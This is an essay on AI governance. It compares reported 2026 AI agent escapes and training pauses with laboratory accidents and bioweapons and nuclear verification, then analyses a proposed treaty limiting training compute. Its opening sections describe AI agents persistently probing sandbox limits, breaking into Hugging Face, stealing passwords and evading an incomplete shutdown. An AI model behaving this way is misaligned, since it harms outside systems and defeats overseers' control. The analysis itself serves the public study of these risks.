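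The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump announced on September 29, gave the signatories much less than they had asked for. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Amodei finds these steps encouraging and similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Auditors may find problems sooner, but none of the measures limits how fast a company develops its models.

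### What AI escapes share with laboratory accidents

Several of the AI escapes began with a barrier that someone had set up wrongly. Meta blamed a misconfiguration for its case, as did OpenAI for the September escape. The damaged drain at Pirbright and the expired disinfectant in Lanzhou were similar failures, because a careful inspection could have found them in advance. AI companies can inspect their barriers automatically and as often as they like, but they also change their systems much more often than a laboratory changes its plumbing. According to OpenAI's technical report, several unrelated changes made over days or weeks can combine to open a gap.

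People in both fields have also dealt with the problem they could see and then resumed activity too soon. British officials lifted restrictions in 2007 before they had found every farm infected with foot-and-mouth disease, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over a system.

Laboratories and AI companies also both commonly report accidents late, and neither gains much by announcing one that nobody else has noticed. The delays at AI companies have been shorter. Google took about four months, whereas a Russian president did not admit the Sverdlovsk accident until 13 years after it happened. This comparison is somewhat biased in favor of AI companies, because it leaves out any incidents they have not yet disclosed.

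The organisation responsible for an accident usually does much of the investigating. Spanish investigators used an inventory supplied by CReSA to examine CReSA's possible role in the swine fever outbreak, and OpenAI wrote the main account of the July attack. OpenAI also brought in outsiders, including the security firm CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research. Hugging Face provided a stronger check because it could compare its own records of the attack with OpenAI's. By contrast, nobody outside Russia has a sample from Irkutsk to test.

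### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike a virus, an AI agent may search for a way out. OpenAI describes a model that often kept trying when it met the limits of its sandbox, where earlier models had simply stopped and returned to the user. Suppose, for illustration, that a barrier has a flaw which any single attempt has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding. If 1,000 agents each make ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

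1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63 per cent.

The agents in July also shared what they found, so one agent's success could help all the others. A flaw that would hardly matter in a biological laboratory can therefore be serious at an AI company.

AI agents also multiply differently from pathogens. A laboratory escape usually starts with one infected worker or one leak, and the pathogen then needs hosts and time to multiply. A company may start hundreds of agents at once from the same model, all with the same faults. But if the company corrects the model, it can replace every copy it controls, whereas nobody can recall a virus from the people it has infected.

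The company can also shut its agents down, which is not possible with a virus outside the laboratory. But shutdowns can be incomplete or fail. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the attack, then found another version, with little traffic, on July 29. This resembles the incomplete inactivation of a pathogen. On September 20, the automatic shutdown did not work when OpenAI needed it. A company can also shut a model down only on computers it controls, so it loses that option if someone steals the model or the model copies itself to an outside machine.

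AI companies keep much better records than biologists do. Biologists seldom know how many times they have handled a pathogen without an accident, but Anthropic could search 141,000 stored test runs. If each of the three breaches came from a single run, the rate was about one in 47,000. This rate doesn't transfer easily to other tests, because many runs may have given the agent no opportunity to do harm and a newer model may behave quite differently.

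The damage from the AI incidents of 2026 has also been easier to repair than that from the Lanzhou leak. Hugging Face could replace its stolen passwords within days, while some people in Lanzhou may live with brucellosis for years. This does not hold for AI in general, since a similar attack on a hospital or a power network could kill people.

Scientists who decide not to make a virus spread between ferrets avoid creating the danger, but an AI company that decides not to test a model's hacking ability still has the model and knows less about it. The company could test the model with all the safeguards of a finished product switched on, and OpenAI found that its models were then over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around them. But such a test would not show what the model could do if someone removed the safeguards. Halting hacking tests alone would therefore be a poor form of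 restraint. A company has to either contain the tests better or stop before it trains the model.

### How much restraint the pauses amount to

Three of the five pauses followed escapes. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of what its own researchers had seen, and Anthropic's November delay followed no particular incident. These companies therefore do not stop only after they have harmed someone. But both decisions came after months of incidents and public criticism, and there is no way to tell whether either company would have made its decision without them.

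The pauses are somewhat surprising if competition is as powerful as opponents of halts and many company leaders claim. In the earlier example, an actor that gave up all its work lost 10 and would stop alone only if the added risk of disaster was above 10 per cent. A company loses much less from a short pause. If the gain of 10 accrues evenly over a year, a six-week delay loses about 1.2, because six weeks is about 12 per cent of a year. The delay is then worthwhile, even for a company acting alone, if better safeguards reduce the risk of disaster by just over 1 percentage point. A company can reasonably take a short pause and still refuse a long one, so a series of short pauses is weak evidence that companies would accept a permanent halt.

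Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, the delay would use up nearly half its lead. But METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At double speed, the 46 weeks left in a year after a six-week delay would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace, compared with 104 for a year without the delay.

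Anthropic had gone public on November 19, and its shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei published his essay announcing the delay. The company announced other news that day, so the rise is weak evidence about the cost of a delay. It does count against Kurzweil's claim that giving up a technology is economic suicide, at least when a company gives it up for six weeks.

All the halts in training were shorter than the biologists' moratoria. The longest known so far lasted weeks, compared with seven months for recombinant DNA, a year for bird flu and three years for the research that stayed on hold under the American funding pause. AI develops faster, so a month's delay may matter more than one in virology, but a month gives people no more time to think in AI than in virology. An outside committee needs about as long to review a safety argument in either field.

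The most useful step may be training without live internet access, which OpenAI had adopted before its September pause. Like the use of weakened bacteria after Asilomar, it is a lasting change in how the work is done, and it makes the work safer without reducing the amount of it. But OpenAI can drop the rule whenever it considers its other safeguards adequate, whereas NIH could withhold money from a laboratory that ignored the rules on recombinant DNA.

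These pauses are good evidence that a company can halt expensive work at short notice and use the time to find real faults, but not that it would stay stopped while a rival pulled ahead. Anthropic may face that choice in January 2027, when it decides whether its safeguards are good enough to begin training. It has promised to extend the delay if they are not. An extension would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage, and be the most convincing evidence of restraint, if a competitor had just released a better model.

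## Whether a ban on rivals can be verified

Anthropic can see when a rival releases a better model, but not what the rival is training in private. Governments that agree to stop a line of research have the same problem, because each will want to verify that the others have stopped too. The hardest case is in biology, where a leading member of a treaty broke it on a huge scale.

### A treaty without inspectors

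The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, and 189 states had joined by 2025. Members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but the convention set up no body to inspect them. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. In 2022 Russia asked the Council to investigate its claims about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine, but only China voted with Russia and the request failed.

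The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its secret weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes whose tens of thousands of staff worked on anthrax, smallpox, plague and Marburg virus at dozens of sites. The Sverdlovsk anthrax release of 1979 made Western governments suspicious, but they had no right to send inspectors. They learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, about 15 years after Biopreparat was founded.

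In 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to let one another visit biological sites. Russia never opened its main military sites, and the visits ended within a few years.

### Why inspectors struggle in biology

A vaccine factory and a weapons factory both grow microbes in steel tanks, concentrate them and often freeze-dry them. The Biological Weapons Convention permits work on dangerous organisms for peaceful purposes, including defence against an attack, so an inspector who finds anthrax bacteria in a laboratory has not necessarily found a violation. A weapons programme can also keep its stock in a few vials, regrow it when needed, and sterilise the tanks before inspectors arrive.

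After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq had more power than any treaty is likely to give, and they still needed four years to expose its biological weapons programme. Iraq claimed that its main plant, Al Hakam, made animal feed. The best evidence was purchasing records showing that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin at Al Hakam. Inspectors may therefore learn more from a country's purchasing records than from visiting its facilities.

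From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated an inspection system. The draft would have required states to declare relevant sites, accept visits and allow investigations of suspected breaches. In July 2001 the United States rejected it, arguing that the system would not catch a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of American drug companies and biodefence laboratories. Some other governments also disliked parts of the draft, but the American decision ended the talks because they needed consensus.

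The American objection was strong for a small, well-hidden programme but weaker for one the size of Biopreparat, whose managers would have had to give visiting experts a consistent false story across dozens of sites. Inspectors also don't have to catch every cheat to deter cheating. In the earlier race example, an actor facing a 7 per cent risk gained 3 by proceeding alone, so a penalty of 30 would deter it if it thought the chance of detection was above 10 per cent.

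In 2022 members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen it, and verification was among the group's subjects. The group was supposed to finish in time for a review conference due by 2027. In September 2026 NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* said that the convention faced "a defining test". In late November, Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argued that new measures must also cover risks from AI and threats to agriculture and equipment. A broader convention would address the dangers better, but inspectors would have more to check.

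The UN secretary-general can already send experts to investigate alleged uses of chemical or biological weapons, under rules that the General Assembly approved in 1990. Russia, China and 16 other countries asked for a review of those rules in October 2026, according to the Russian state media report *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (Sputnik, 2026). A review could modernise the investigations or restrict them, depending on what its sponsors want. In either case, an investigation of an attack comes too late to stop a secret programme.

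### Smallpox and uranium

Governments have had more success confining a single virus. After WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, laboratories destroyed or handed over their stocks until only two authorised stocks remained, one at the CDC in Atlanta and one in Russia. WHO inspects both sites. Few laboratories had reason to resist, since the disease was gone and the vaccine uses a different virus.

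The inspections show that the two known stocks of smallpox virus are secure, but they can't rule out others. The Soviet Union developed smallpox as a weapon while it openly held an authorised stock, and the Russian institute that now keeps the virus once belonged to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons agency. In 2014 NIH found vials of the virus that no inventory had listed for decades. Confinement also depends on the virus being hard to make. In 2017 Canadian scientists announced that they had built horsepox, a related virus, from DNA ordered by mail.

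Nuclear inspectors have an easier task because a bomb needs kilograms of enriched uranium or plutonium, which only large and expensive plants can produce. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the International Atomic Energy Agency tracks this material by monitoring more than 700 declared facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals that reveal tampering.

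Inspectors who count declared material can miss a secret plant. Iraq ran a nuclear weapons programme before 1991 despite regular IAEA inspections. The agency later gained wider access, and intelligence from member governments helped it discover undeclared work in Iran and North Korea.

Countries have also limited treaties to what they could check. The nuclear test ban of 1963 left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect. The START treaty of 1991 limited missiles and bombers, which are large enough to count, and led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted those inspections although they deeply distrusted each other.

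Technical means of verification were not enough to control nuclear weapons without a political bargain. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One contrasts the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The treaty became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. If that explanation is right, China is unlikely to accept an AI agreement that freezes an American lead, however good the inspections are.

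### A proposed agreement on AI

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as do Yudkowsky and Soares. Their draft agreement would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people knew how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in every other country. It would treat AI chips roughly as nuclear inspectors treat uranium, because developers need thousands of these specialised chips to train a frontier model.

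The first step is a limit on training compute, counted in arithmetic operations:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must submit its code and data in advance, use only approved methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Below 10²², anyone may train a model without asking.

A separate limit of 10²³ operations covers further training of models that existed before the agreement. The main limit is strict, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had already used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model released in 2024. The main limit gives inspectors a number to check, but it does not cover improvements that require little training, such as letting a finished model calculate for longer before it answers.

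The second step is to gather chips where inspectors can watch them. Every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared data centre within 120 days. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a smaller, unmonitored cluster would take too long to reach the ban level to be practical.

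Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a secret data centre with 100,000 H100 chips, and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Medium-sized clusters of about 100 to 1,000 chips are a serious gap because, if training speeds up in proportion to the number of chips, 100 H100s would reach the ban's limit in about four months and 1,000 would reach it in 12 days. The limit is low enough that one illegal run should not be disastrous with 2025 methods, but a country could repeat the run or continue it.

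Inspectors at a declared centre must also tell whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one. They could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and repeat some of the declared calculations. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training needs much faster ones than running a model does. If they still could not tell, the operator would have to switch the chips off. These checks would work best at commercial centres, because armed forces and intelligence agencies may refuse to let a rival's inspectors into their own large clusters. Chips that could securely report their own use would help, but Scher and colleagues expect them to take another two to five years to develop.

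In the third step, inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared centre. This is feasible because so few companies can make the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, has about 90 per cent of the market, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of one essential machine. Tracking would reveal new chips being diverted but would not find chips bought or smuggled earlier. China is also building its own supply chain, which foreign inspectors would find harder to monitor.

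The last step restricts research that would undermine the others. It covers better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train one model across many scattered clusters, and more efficient AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, watch for unexplained job changes and place auditors in some organisations, while governments would offer whistleblowers asylum. The leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, so a country would have trouble recruiting many of them in secret. But Scher and colleagues accept that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach unnoticed. Biopreparat also gives reason not to rely on whistleblowers, since it had a much larger staff and kept most of its secrets for 15 years.

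Under the draft's rules for surprise inspections, a country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the agreement's executive council approved the inspection by consensus. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem because a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote to stop it.

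Each country could still rely on its own spies and satellites. If sanctions failed, the draft would also permit sabotage or military strikes against a violator's AI equipment. Such threats may deter a small country. But an attack on an American or Chinese data centre could start a war between nuclear powers, so each of the two might doubt that the other would carry one out.

### How a fixed limit erodes

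Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years a fixed compute limit permits capabilities that once needed *rᵗ* times as much compute. Based on past trends, Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed falls threefold each year. At that rate, after three years, 10²⁴ operations would achieve what once took 3³, or 27, times as many.

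To keep permitted models no more capable than before, the coalition would have to lower the limit to about 4 × 10²² operations. The largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink 27-fold, from 16 H100s to about 0.6 of one. Inspectors would then have to look for individual chips, and before long for powerful home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and say that doing so would be morally undesirable. On these figures, a ban without research limits might within a few years require the kind of surveillance that opponents of halts warn about.

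The research restrictions are meant to slow the erosion. A lack of large training runs would probably slow it too, because scientists could not test their ideas at full scale. The table shows how much depends on the resulting rate, but only the threefold rate comes from past data.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | What a fixed limit permits after 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | What once needed 27 times as much | 59,000 times |
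| 1.5-fold | 3.4 times | 58 times |
| 1.2-fold | 1.7 times | 6 times |

An agreement meant to last decades could survive the slowest rate of progress if its members lowered the limit from time to time, but it could hardly survive the fastest. How long it lasts therefore depends mostly on the research restrictions, which are also the hardest part to verify. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of progress at the usual rate.

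Threefold may also be too low, since *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold a year. At 60-fold, the safe size of an unmonitored cluster would fall below one H100 in about eight months. Such a wide range of estimates is a poor basis for setting a limit in advance.

### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

Barnett, who also helped to write the proposed agreement, asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided that they had to. He lists 15 developments that might prevent it, in four groups:

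- Governments lose track of chips, or can't trust the devices that monitor them.
- Compute limits stop working, because training becomes cheaper or spreads across many small clusters.
- Someone creates or releases a catastrophically dangerous model.
- Politics prevents action, for example because the economy depends on AI, companies lobby against limits, or states refuse inspections.

Barnett rates four of the 15 as reversible. For instance, governments that refuse inspections can change their minds. He considers another five almost impossible to reverse. Two of these are new knowledge about how to build AI, gained through gradual progress or a new approach. The other three concern dangerous models that someone has developed, released, or allowed to operate and copy themselves without human help.

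The main problem with a finished model is that nobody can prove they have deleted it. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. A government could destroy every copy and still fail to convince its rivals. Developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but a few are enough to run it. Barnett concludes that restrictions must begin before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model.

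His definition of such a model is very broad, and includes systems that could substantially help to build a more dangerous one, or that someone could modify to do so. Amodei already says that AI increasingly helps to build its successors, so a strict reader might think the moment has passed. Barnett admits that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance. He takes this as a reason to act early, but it also means that people could repeat the warning every year and nobody could show it was wrong.

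Barnett's immediate proposals are easier to defend, because they would be useful even if the point of no return is far away. Governments could require new chips to report their location, encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips, and protect whistleblowers at AI companies. He expects the drawbacks to be fairly small. That may be too optimistic, since renting would make everyone more dependent on a few large companies, and foreign customers might prefer chips that don't report their location.

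### Which technology is easier to police

| Activity | Visible inputs | Number of actors | Ease of copying | Military value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building nuclear weapons | Uranium or plutonium, and large plants to produce it | Nine states have them | Designs copy easily, the material does not | Very high |
| Making dangerous pathogens | Few that differ from those for vaccines | Many laboratories have suitable equipment | Organisms reproduce, and genetic sequences travel as data | Limited for most armies, since the weapons are hard to control |
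| Training frontier AI | Thousands of specialised chips and a large power supply | A few companies, mostly American or Chinese | Methods copy easily, chips do not | Potentially very high |
| Running a finished AI model | A few chips | Anyone with a copy | Very easy | Potentially very high |

Training frontier AI is currently easier to detect than making a pathogen, because a large data centre is visible from space and uses as much electricity as a town. Nuclear weapons are even easier to police, because fissile material, unlike computing power, does not become three times more effective each year. But a finished AI model may be harder to control than a pathogen, because handling a pathogen requires laboratory skill.

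A ban also needs better verification when people have stronger reasons to cheat. A ban on making flu more transmissible might hold with weak checks because the work has little military or commercial value, although a secret military programme could evade it. Advanced AI could bring enormous profits and military power, so an AI ban would need much better verification, even though the inputs to AI are easier to see.

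How quickly a country could resume AI development after leaving an agreement also matters. It could reuse the chips in its data centres at once, whereas a country that had to build a chip industry first might need a decade. Scher and colleagues considered requiring countries to destroy their chips, but chose to let countries keep them so that people could go on using existing AI. This would make their agreement easier to accept, but would give other countries less warning if one left.

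### The dialogue between the United States and China

In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks on AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two governments promised to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a direct channel for AI incidents. These commitments include no limits on AI and no inspections.

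An incident channel between the US and China could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power network, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the two sides had yet to settle what counts as an incident and who would answer the call.

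Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would advance the dialogue there, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. He wanted the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models. It is unclear from reports of the meeting whether a session of the dialogue took place. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). China's state news agency reported more generally that Xi wanted AI to stay under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

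VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the military understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Even a written version would be very hard to verify, because an officer who thinks carefully about a machine's recommendation looks the same from outside as one who approves it automatically.

The two countries are also still in dispute over chips. Three days before the meeting, the United States tightened its export rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Export licences create records that would help inspectors trace chips later. But the restrictions also encourage smuggling and give China more reason to build its own supply chain, both of which would make a future agreement harder to verify.

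In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, the article reports.

Modest talks can lead to a serious treaty, and Barnett, like Scher and colleagues, would begin with exchanges of information. But START took nine years of on-and-off negotiation, and the weapons it covered stayed about as easy to count throughout. If an AI treaty took as long and the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, developers would need nearly 20,000 times less by the time it was signed.
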